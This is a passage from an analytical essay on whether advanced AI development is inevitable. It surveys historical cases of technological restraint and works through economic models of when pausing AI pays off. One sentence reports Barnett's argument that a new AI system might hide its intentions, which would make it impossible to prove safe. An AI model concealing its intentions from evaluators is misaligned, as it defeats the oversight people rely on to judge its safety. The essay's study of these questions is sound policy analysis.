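In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones but denies that this fixes their order. People can make bigger shields without first making bigger arrows, and could in principle develop defenses against cyberattacks before the attacks themselves. Drago calls the Mechanize view technocalvinism, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual people, so he too has a commercial interest in whether development is inevitable.

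Drago tests the claim of convergence against the example of the Aztecs. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never built carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. The Romans made an exceptionally durable concrete, but the recipe was then lost for nearly two thousand years.

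These examples refute the idea that invention follows automatically wherever it is possible, but they fit Dafoe's account quite well. The Aztecs' neighbors had no carts either, so none of them gained an advantage over the Aztecs by using one. Carts came into use in Mexico after a society that had them conquered it. Today's AI companies aren't isolated from each other the way the Aztecs were from societies with carts.

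Even if a capability arrives on schedule, its effects may depend on the society that receives it. Printers in China had movable type about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but casting type for thousands of characters was laborious, and printing changed Europe much faster than it changed China.

Drago makes a stronger point about the logic of the essay. The founders first make a claim about technologies in general, then narrow it to those that offer quick, overwhelming advantages. If the founders then judge a technology's importance by whether people adopted it, no example could ever prove them wrong, because anything people gave up would count as not important enough. They could avoid this circularity by stating in advance what counts as an overwhelming advantage. AI would meet almost any reasonable definition, so the circularity weakens their argument less in the case of AI. The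 question is then whether people have ever held back a technology that met the same definition.

Drago's main example of successful steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidized solar power long before it could compete, and it got cheaper as factories made more of it. This is differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. Mechanize would reply that energy is a case where substitutes exist. That reply has some force, but solar power became a good substitute because people paid to improve it. Drago wants similar funding for AI that assists workers and for narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

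In 2025, when AI agents still failed often, he argued that AI was more useful as an assistant than as a replacement. This part of his argument has held up poorly now that frontier models finish tasks that take a person a week. The models' judgment is still weak, which leaves work for people, but it would be risky to assume that will last.

People's choices have also changed the timing of AI development. Google published the design of the transformer when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors, and according to Drago, most people inside the company did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. That estimate is hard to establish, because somebody else might have made similar choices a few years later. Still, the two-year gap between the chips for GPT-4 and the model itself can't settle how much such choices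 mattered, since the supply of chips also depended on what people chose to buy.

Chance and individual judgment can matter even more. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. A nuclear war could have stopped technical progress for a long time, in which case the condition in Bostrom's conjecture would not have been met. We can learn little from Petrov's decision about the order in which computer chips are developed, but it does show that a civilization able to make them was not guaranteed to survive.

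### A belief that can make itself true

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, ask what someone has to assume in order to predict a transformation by AI at all. They divide believers into "strong" ones, who consider the transformation certain, and "weak" ones, who consider it likely. Skeptics are weak if they make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, and strong if they think such forecasts are worthless. The two political scientists argue that the camps disagree less about engineering than about three other questions:

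1. Can anything that isn't biological be intelligent, and could people recognize it if it were?
2. How far into the future can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Does progress speed up, stay steady or slow down over the long run?

They address the last of these by comparing how fast bottlenecks and innovations grow. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and progress accelerates, but if bottlenecks grow faster, progress stalls. Economists have found signs of the second pattern. One estimate is that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, which means researchers' total effort would have to double in that time to keep the same pace. AI that does research might supply that effort, so we can't infer much from this finding about AI that can.

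Both sides have reason to be modest about long-range forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from trends such as coal production and predicted that progress would become practically infinite by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a leading critic of forecasts that growth will keep accelerating, used S-shaped curves, which rise and then level off. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it reached about 92%.

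Some of the doubts Fisher and Severini described in January 2025 have weakened as models have improved, but their best point doesn't depend on those doubts. They argue that if AI able to match people in every area becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Each company builds because it expects the others to build, and in doing so confirms what the others expected.

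The first atomic bomb shows that a race can drive development even when the race is partly imaginary. The United States began its project out of fear that Germany would get there first. In 1942, the German army gave up on building a bomb in time for the war, and by late 1944 the Americans had good evidence that Germany had none. They carried on and tested a bomb in July 1945.

AI companies can see their rivals' products, so their belief in a race is better founded. But each might prefer to go slower if it expected the others to do so, in which case the race depends partly on their expectations. Dafoe accepts that people have some agency but objects to giving them a naive idea of where they have it. Someone who pushes against strong competition may achieve nothing, while the same effort elsewhere could have a lasting effect. His view and that of Fisher and Severini could both be right, since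 the belief in inevitability can strengthen the race even if giving it up is not enough to end it.

### What people have left unbuilt

If the determinists are right about history, people should rarely have given up a promising technology. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, collected by his own count about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. He said many of them still needed much more analysis.

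Some technologies were delayed without anyone planning it. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas's summary of the project, includes the example of the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving. It appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years. In England, investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. People deliberately decided against other technologies. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The Soviet Union gave up an early version of the internet. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust.

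The reasons vary, and some have nothing to do with caution. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after 1900 partly to the idea that gasoline cars were more masculine, but limited batteries seem at least as good an explanation. His other reasons include bureaucratic rivalry and lack of money. His list is therefore good evidence that feasible technologies can go unbuilt for a long time, but weaker evidence that societies can hold back a technology because they fear it.

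### Three times biologists held back

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a common gut bacterium, but postponed the experiment when colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of experiment. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded.

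Whoever went first could make a career and perhaps a fortune, yet the scientists chose to pause, and there is no known breach. The pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. By 1978 researchers had produced human insulin in bacteria, and US regulators approved it for patients in 1982. The scientists did steer the technology, but the pause worked largely because they expected to continue, so it would be a poor model for a permanent ban.

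Biologists have tried to hold back human germline editing for longer. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that a child will inherit and can pass on. Many countries ban it, and scientists have repeatedly called for restraint. Its appeal is limited because parents who carry a serious genetic disease can often have doctors select an unaffected embryo instead, and a country that hoped for more capable citizens would have to wait about twenty years for the first of them to grow up.

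The restraint failed in November 2018, when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By the end of 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed another such birth outside his project, although several startups had begun to raise money for research on embryo editing. The breach didn't force others to follow, because the twins gave China no advantage. A single breach could matter far more if it produced a much stronger AI model.

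Mirror bacteria are a newer concern. Molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed versions, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same versions to build their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognize such bacteria, and that the bacteria could spread with few natural enemies. The scientists recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria and that funders not support attempts to. Some of the signatories had worked toward mirror cells.

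Nobody could have built a mirror organism at the time, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. There was also little reason to build one, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules for medicines without making whole organisms. The restraint has held so far, but it hasn't been tested. The case is most useful as an example of timing, because people find it far easier to give up a technology before companies, careers and customers depend on it.

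### Reactors, sunshades and bombs

Civil nuclear power was already an established industry when governments and the public began to restrain it. In the United States, stricter regulation and public opposition drove up costs from about 1970, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 strengthened the opposition. No reactor ordered after 1978 went into operation until 2023. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country shut its last plants in 1990. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

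Critics of nuclear power tend to understate the incentive to build it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that countries holding back nuclear power have sometimes each lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, partly because coal pollutes the air. It also estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times more expensive to build. Oversight was this strict partly because people blame regulators for approving a plant that later fails but give them no credit for one that runs well.

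This restraint lasted for decades in some countries and never took hold in others. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, and China has built dozens. Italy could go without nuclear power and not be conquered or ruined because it could import electricity and burn gas. The history of civil nuclear power therefore supports Mechanize's point about substitutes. It also shows that voters and regulators can hold back a profitable industry for forty years while the rest of the economy keeps growing.

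Solar geoengineering has no such close substitute. The usual proposal is to spread tiny particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its potential value at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. The group estimates the cost at one to ten billion dollars a year, about a thousandth as much, which a single rich country could pay.

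Yet opponents have stopped even very small experiments. Harvard researchers planned to release up to about two kilograms of chalk-like dust from a balloon and study how it behaved. In 2021 they wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024. That June the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a test in which researchers sprayed sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier.

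The restraint on large-scale use of solar geoengineering has held but looks less secure than it did. According to AI Impacts, publications on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years after the editor of a leading climate journal broke an informal taboo on it. In 2025 a British government agency funded small outdoor experiments, and a startup called Stardust raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. A cooler planet would benefit billions of people, but no one has an easy way to charge them for it. AI Impacts considers this difficulty in making money the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

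Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of whether countries can hold back from a technology, because the advantage goes directly to the country that has them. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The survey in Verfassungsblog counts roughly 31 to 38 weapons programs that countries started or considered, most of which they abandoned. If ten countries built a bomb, counting South Africa, then about 70% of these programs ended without one. Some of the programs were only vague intentions, so the figure slightly overstates how often countries held back.

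South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It built six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk ended the program after he took office in 1989, and by 1991 the country had dismantled the weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. De Klerk told the public about the program in 1993. South Africa had less reason to keep the bombs when he ended the program, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The government also wanted to escape its international isolation, and it may not have wanted to leave the bombs to the Black majority government that would probably succeed it.

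In most of the other cases, countries gave up their plans because an ally promised protection, a larger power threatened them, or the materials were too hard to get. Barnett and colleagues are right that restraint did not prevent the invention of nuclear weapons or remove the large arsenals. But their comparison to a stream of water doesn't fit the fact that most countries able to build these weapons have not done so. Competition pushed states toward building them, but other states managed to change those incentives.

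### What carries over to AI

Some of these technologies may have been too weak to be worth building, and people may now mistake good engineering judgment for restraint. One check is whether each technology worked where people used it. Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA clearly did. Particles from large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth, so the basic idea of geoengineering works too, though its side effects are uncertain. The question is fully open only for mirror bacteria.

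Restraint can also weaken a technology. Early on, every doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of the next plant by a steady fraction. AI Impacts explains that once fewer companies built reactors, they learned less about building them cheaply. The higher costs then became an argument against building more. A limit on training compute might similarly slow the search for better AI methods.

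Maas worries about the opposite mistake. People remember the weapons that states built despite a treaty, but a project that a committee rejected may survive only as a footnote, or not at all. He therefore thinks his list is too short. That is plausible, and the survey does disprove the claim that restraint never works. But even a longer list of successes wouldn't show whether restraint works one time in two or one time in fifty, because nobody has counted all the technologies that people tried and failed to hold back.

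The hardest objection is that AI pays sooner and more widely than any of the six technologies. Maas accepts much of it. According to Verfassungsblog, restraint was easier where a technology took long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, where a single institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it. Several AI companies compete, and they sell every generation of their models, which helps pay for the next. A company that builds a better model can charge for it directly, whereas nobody could charge directly for a cooler climate. The same model may also be useful to a bank, a hospital and an army.

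None of the six cases combines quick private profit with a large military advantage, so they don't show whether people can resist both at once. Encryption comes closer, since it had commercial and military uses and governments failed to contain it. But anyone could run encryption software on an ordinary computer, while training a frontier model still takes tens of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. In that respect AI is more like enriched uranium, at least until better methods make those chips unnecessary.

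Another difference from nuclear power may matter even more: a single AI system might be enough to cause a global catastrophe, as AI Impacts points out. If two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, a country that blocks most of them removes most of the danger. But if one AI system could cause a catastrophe, the partial success people had in limiting reactors and bombs would not be enough. The fact that some restraint is possible would then be much less reassuring for AI than for most technologies. People still dispute whether one system could do that much damage.

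Supporters of a global ban think the temptation to build stronger AI rests on a mistake. *Can a technology really be stopped?* makes this case as an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The companion points out that the United States strictly regulates drugs, housing and even hairdressers, and argues that it often regulates them too much. A ban could be narrow, leaving today's chatbots and suitably limited medical AI in use. Countries would then give up only the additional benefits of stronger systems, and those benefits would not exist if superintelligence would kill its owners.

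Hairdressing licenses are poor evidence that rival states can restrain each other. The point about temptation is better, because Dafoe's mechanism only works if a technology gives its adopter an advantage, and a fatal technology doesn't. But leaders disagree about whether superintelligence would be fatal, and they can't tell which model would be the first dangerous one. Until that model is built, each stronger model may bring in more money and military power, so a government could approve the next one even if it sincerely wanted to stop before building a fatal system.

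## When to act if a choice cannot be taken back

If nobody can recognize the first dangerous model in advance, governments have to decide when to stop without knowing how much time they have. They may give up great benefits unnecessarily by stopping early, or lose the ability to stop by waiting.

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they have seen its effects, companies and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car, whose worst problem, a British royal commission thought in the early 1900s, was the dust it threw up from unpaved roads. Planners could still have built cities differently then, but they had little reason to.

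Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. It gives reasons to worry about acting both early and late, so it doesn't settle when to act. That depends on how much people could learn by waiting and what they would lose.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a country is considering flooding a wild valley to make a reservoir. If it leaves the valley alone this year, it can still flood it next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that leaving the valley alone is worth more than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, because the country may learn in the meantime how valuable the valley is. This extra worth is called option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same idea that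 year.

Option value exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk. But the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, explains that it requires three things at once: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The country gains nothing by putting off its decision if it wouldn't learn anything about the valley in the meantime.

A small model with two periods applies this to AI. A developer can build a powerful system now or one period later. Building now brings an early benefit B, which waiting forfeits. With probability p this kind of AI is dangerous, and building it causes a loss L that nobody can undo. If the developer waits, tests reveal the danger, where there is one, with probability q, and then nobody builds. If the tests find nothing, the developer builds in the second period and gets the same later benefits as before. Waiting lowers the expected loss from pL to p(1 −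 q)L, so the developer gains

pqL − B

As an invented example, let B = 10, p = 5% and L = 1,000. Waiting for perfect tests avoids an expected loss of 50 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 40. If the tests would catch the danger only one time in five, waiting avoids an expected loss of 10 and just breaks even. If the tests are worse than that, the developer should build now or not at all.

Now add a rival who builds during the wait with probability s, whatever the tests find. Waiting prevents the loss only if the rival doesn't build, so the gain becomes

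(1 − s)pqL − B

With perfect tests, waiting breaks even when s, the chance that a rival builds, is 80%. If the tests catch half the dangers, it breaks even at 60%. If they catch a fifth, waiting is a mistake whenever s is above zero.

This formula assumes that either every developer's AI is dangerous or none is. If each AI instead has its own separate 5% chance of causing the loss, even a rival who is certain to build lowers the gain from waiting only from 40 to 37.5, because the developer who waits still removes one of two dangers. A careless rival weakens the case for waiting. If the rival's AI has a 10% chance of causing the loss, and building first would have kept the rival out, waiting with perfect tests breaks even when the rival has a 40% chance of building, rather than 80%. "If we don't build it, they will" is therefore a much stronger argument when the danger is shared, or when building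 first would keep out a careless rival, than when each AI's danger is separate.

The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that the delay ends when it should and that whoever decides bears the whole loss. Even with perfect tests, a company that expected to bear only a tenth of the loss would weigh 5 against 10 and build at once.

### What people disagree about when they argue over a pause

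Two people can agree that the risk is 5% and still disagree about a pause, because one expects the developer to use it to test for dangerous behavior and the other expects the developer to build a bigger data center. In the model, they disagree about q. A delay with no plan for learning anything has a q near zero, however frightening the technology is. So people campaigning for a pause need to show what people would learn during it, as well as how bad things could get.

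It is harder to say whether researchers can learn enough about advanced AI without building it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives with time whether or not the country develops the land. That is reasonable for a valley, which biologists can study before it is developed. AI researchers can study existing models while they wait, but they can't test a system that doesn't exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help them. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing there.

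Training a model and testing it only on closed machines is a way of building partway. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions about option value need changing when a developer can choose how much to build. Building partway is a sensible middle course if the developer can still turn back afterwards. Barnett at MIRI thinks it can't, since nobody could verify that the developer had deleted a dangerous model. If he is right, Bostrom's pause comes after the irreversible step. Bostrom could reply that a copy on a guarded server is still much less dangerous than one in general use, which seems true if the server is secure enough.

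The value of s, which reflects whether others will wait, can change. Tests that clearly demonstrated a danger might persuade the rival to wait too, so that s would be lowest when it mattered most, but the rival would have to trust the evidence.

### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

Some parts of the economy can wait longer than others before adopting a new technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology starts out no better than the old one but improves faster. It may also lead to a disaster, for example because people find very harmful uses for it, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back to the old one.

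Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. In their main example the chance starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. In the simplest version of the model, a sector should switch to the new technology once

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − g₁)]

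N and O are a year's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the sector's gain this year. On the right, μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is how fast it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket contains the lasting loss to a sector that gets stuck, which is the old technology's output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. The damage is δ times the sector's output, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates of the two technologies.

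Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%, the old technology's growth at 2% a year and the chance of getting stuck at one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if that technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

Faster growth justifies slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's power. The term 1/(ρ − g₁) is about 71 at the lower growth rate and 500 at the higher one, so lasting damage counts about seven times as much. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. The first sectors should still adopt the technology sooner when growth is faster, after about nine years instead of 18 on these numbers, but the most dangerous sectors should wait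 longer.

The 60-year figure is fragile because the 3.8% growth rate is so close to the 4% discount rate. If growth reaches 4%, the benefits add up to infinity and the model stops working, so it can't handle the explosive growth some people expect from AI. The surprising result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions.

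They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. They argue that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, but accept that early use might teach people more or add to the risk. A bigger problem in the case of AI is that the product keeps changing. Twenty years without serious harm from one set of models would be only weak evidence about the safety of a much stronger model released the year after.

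Their point about private companies depends less on the exact numbers. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt AI too early, and more harmful sectors may adopt it before less harmful ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. They show that a single tax on all uses of AI would slow everyone down but couldn't change who adopts it first. A government could change the order by letting the less harmful sectors go first.

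### How much risk growth is worth

A disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model damages the economy but leaves people alive to learn from it. The economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by a proportion g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. (This δ has nothing to do with the one above.) People should keep running it as long as

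g > δ × v

where v is what a year of life is worth, measured in years of consumption. For the United States Jones puts v at about six, because people there value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year, and v, the value people place on their lives, starts at six. If the yearly extinction risk is 2%, they should never start using AI, because the risk times v is 12%, which exceeds the growth. If the risk is 1%, they should start, but v rises as they get richer, and they should stop once it reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people.

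With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. The value of life then rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

The difference arises because well-being has a ceiling when γ is 2. Under Jones's numbers, well-being is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so it is six today and could not exceed seven even with infinite wealth. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, someone offered infinite wealth should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of the improvement anyway, once Jones allows for discounting and for people dying, so the acceptable risk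 falls to one in fourteen, or about 7%. When γ is 1 there is no ceiling, and infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt γ = 1 for gambles this large.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start, and also allows for the possibility that AI makes people live longer. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

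| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The figures in the last column are much higher because a second hundred years of life can be worth about as much as the first, while a second fortune is worth much less than the first. If AI only made people rich, a few percent risk of extinction would be too much for most of them. If it also doubled their life expectancy, they might reasonably accept a one in four chance of extinction.

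Caring more about the distant future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI only brings wealth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as people discount the future less. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones gets acceptable risks above 90% when he puts enough weight on the future, because later generations would live longer too. This result comes from a model in which the value of the future depends on how many years people live, and longer lives mean more people alive at any time.

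Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and acknowledges that many would disagree. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objected that Jones leaves out the true arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues the gamble. His figures are too high for someone who thinks humanity's survival matters in itself.

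His models also leave out the option of waiting for AI to get safer, though he notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further. The delay would be more useful if somebody funded safety research. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that people who value their lives at typical rates would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on making AI safer, even if the welfare of future generations is ignored.

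### The people who die in the meantime

In the two-period model, waiting forfeits an early benefit B. If advanced AI would cure diseases, part of B is lives saved, and losing those lives is also irreversible. About 170,000 people die every day, and a cure for cancer that AI delivered five years late would come too late for many of them.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that delaying technology sacrifices an enormous amount of well-being, because a civilization spread across the stars could support vast numbers of good lives. But he concluded that anyone who wants as much well-being as possible should care far more about safety than speed. Such a civilization could last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would use up less than 1% of its time. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay that long.

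In a 2026 paper, Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Building it at once would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the chance of killing everyone would have to be below 33%.

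The choice between now and never leaves out waiting for safety research, so Bostrom adds that option next. The table gives the delay he finds best for several levels of starting risk, depending on the share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
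| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense mostly when the risk is high and research is neither very fast nor hopelessly slow. If a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch, so the loss is also about two points.

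Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate seems too high for short delays. He gives everyone a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people are still decades from old age. With the lower rate, his formula gives a best delay of about 11 years for the same 20% risk, or perhaps ten if one allows for death rates rising as people age. Even someone who cares only about people alive today may therefore have reason to wait much longer than his table suggests.

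Other assumptions also change the best delay a lot. With a starting risk of 80% and research that removes 1% of it a year, discounting the future at 3% lengthens the best delay from 14 years to 76. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the delay falls to 27 years. Bostrom adds that a delay of 50 years might make sense if ordinary medicine were about to slow aging drastically.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, and Jones finds that people with low incomes should accept more risk in return for growth. This matters because the people who make these decisions are mostly comfortable. But the argument depends on the old and the poor actually receiving the treatments.

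Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic complained that the conclusion depends heavily on unusual assumptions and that most readers wouldn't realize how much. A reply pointed to the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, which does mention the main restriction. But "surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" is misleading when applied to humanity as a whole, because humanity doesn't die when its present members do.

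For someone who cares mainly about humanity as a whole, the danger of waiting is that something else, such as a war or an engineered disease, might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed that danger against the risk of launching AI and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. He also found that people who value mainly their own survival should accept more risk than humanity should. If so, AI developers could act rationally and still launch AI too early for everyone else.

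### Pauses that do not end

Barnett, of Mechanize, argues for accelerating AI mainly because it could bring cures and wealth to people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he writes that hardly anyone asks him to consider the next billion years outside debates about AI.

Barnett had earlier attacked the assumptions behind *Astronomical Waste*. The paper's argument assumes, for example, that a new population could replace everyone alive today without moral loss, and that our descendants would still have good values after a very long delay. Barnett thinks that if human values are fragile enough for AI to destroy them, a million years of ordinary history might destroy them too. This is a good objection to a delay of a million years, but a much weaker one to a delay of ten years. Jones's work on spending also shows that people can have strong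 reasons for caution even if they don't care about future generations at all.

Barnett also worries that a temporary pause would become permanent. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months, and the suspension turned into a complete phase-out. He expects that nobody could prove a new AI system safe, since it might hide its intentions, so a law requiring such proof could last for decades. Chips and methods might also improve during the pause, so lifting it would cause a sudden jump in capabilities. That prospect would make governments even more reluctant to lift it.

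Bostrom adds that people might keep putting off the launch indefinitely. The people in charge would usually be healthy enough to benefit from waiting, and when they grew old, younger people with the same reason to wait would replace them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one country or international body controlled the decision. But a single authority is also the best protection against a rival who builds during the pause, so it could make a pause both effective and hard to end.

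To include this danger in the two-period model, suppose that safe AI would eventually be worth 1,000, equal in size to the loss from dangerous AI, and that a pause has a probability r of never ending. With perfect tests, the gain from waiting is then 40 − 950r, so a chance of just over 4% that the pause lasts forever would cancel it. On these invented numbers, someone campaigning for a pause should worry almost as much about how it will end as about getting it started. Barnett's range of 10 to 50% is higher than 4%, but it includes pauses of 15 or 20 years, which would lose only part of the benefit.

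Some research pauses have been short. The US government stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and resumed in 2017, and the pause on recombinant DNA ended within a year. Even a long ban is easier to correct than extinction, because people are still alive to repeal it. But for a 70-year-old, a 30-year ban is effectively permanent. A pause can therefore cause irreversible losses for individuals, but an AI that caused human extinction would kill everyone and prevent future generations from existing.

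Regulation can delay useful technology even before the rules take effect. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell 35% after a change in the law threatened to make companies liable for more harm. In a separate commentary, Gans suggests making AI adoption easier to reverse, so that society can benefit from it and still turn back if something goes wrong.

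In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if a sector's chance of getting stuck fell from one half to one tenth, the economy could safely adopt the slower-growing technology everywhere in about 22 years, roughly half the time it would otherwise take. A hospital could reduce its own chance of getting stuck by keeping its old system working and its staff in practice with it. Nothing similar would help with a dangerous AI model whose weights had already leaked.

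## Steering the pace and direction of development

Besides building at full speed or stopping, a developer can build more slowly, wait for safeguards, build a different kind of AI or change who gets it. Each of these options depends on different people.

| What changes | Lever | Who has to act | Intended effect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast | Limits on training, waiting periods, staff moved to safety work | All frontier companies, or a government that can bind them | More time to study each model before a stronger one arrives | A rival carries on, or better methods pile up unused |
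| In what order | Money for defenses, delays for dangerous research | Governments, foundations, developers | The defense exists before the attack | The same tool often serves both |
| Of what kind | Design choices, purchasing, product rules | Developers, large customers, regulators | Models that people can understand and control | The riskier design earns more |
| For whom | Release of weights, prices, rules on access | Developers and governments | A different spread of benefits and power | Open weights can't be recalled, and closed ones concentrate power |

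### Defenses before attacks

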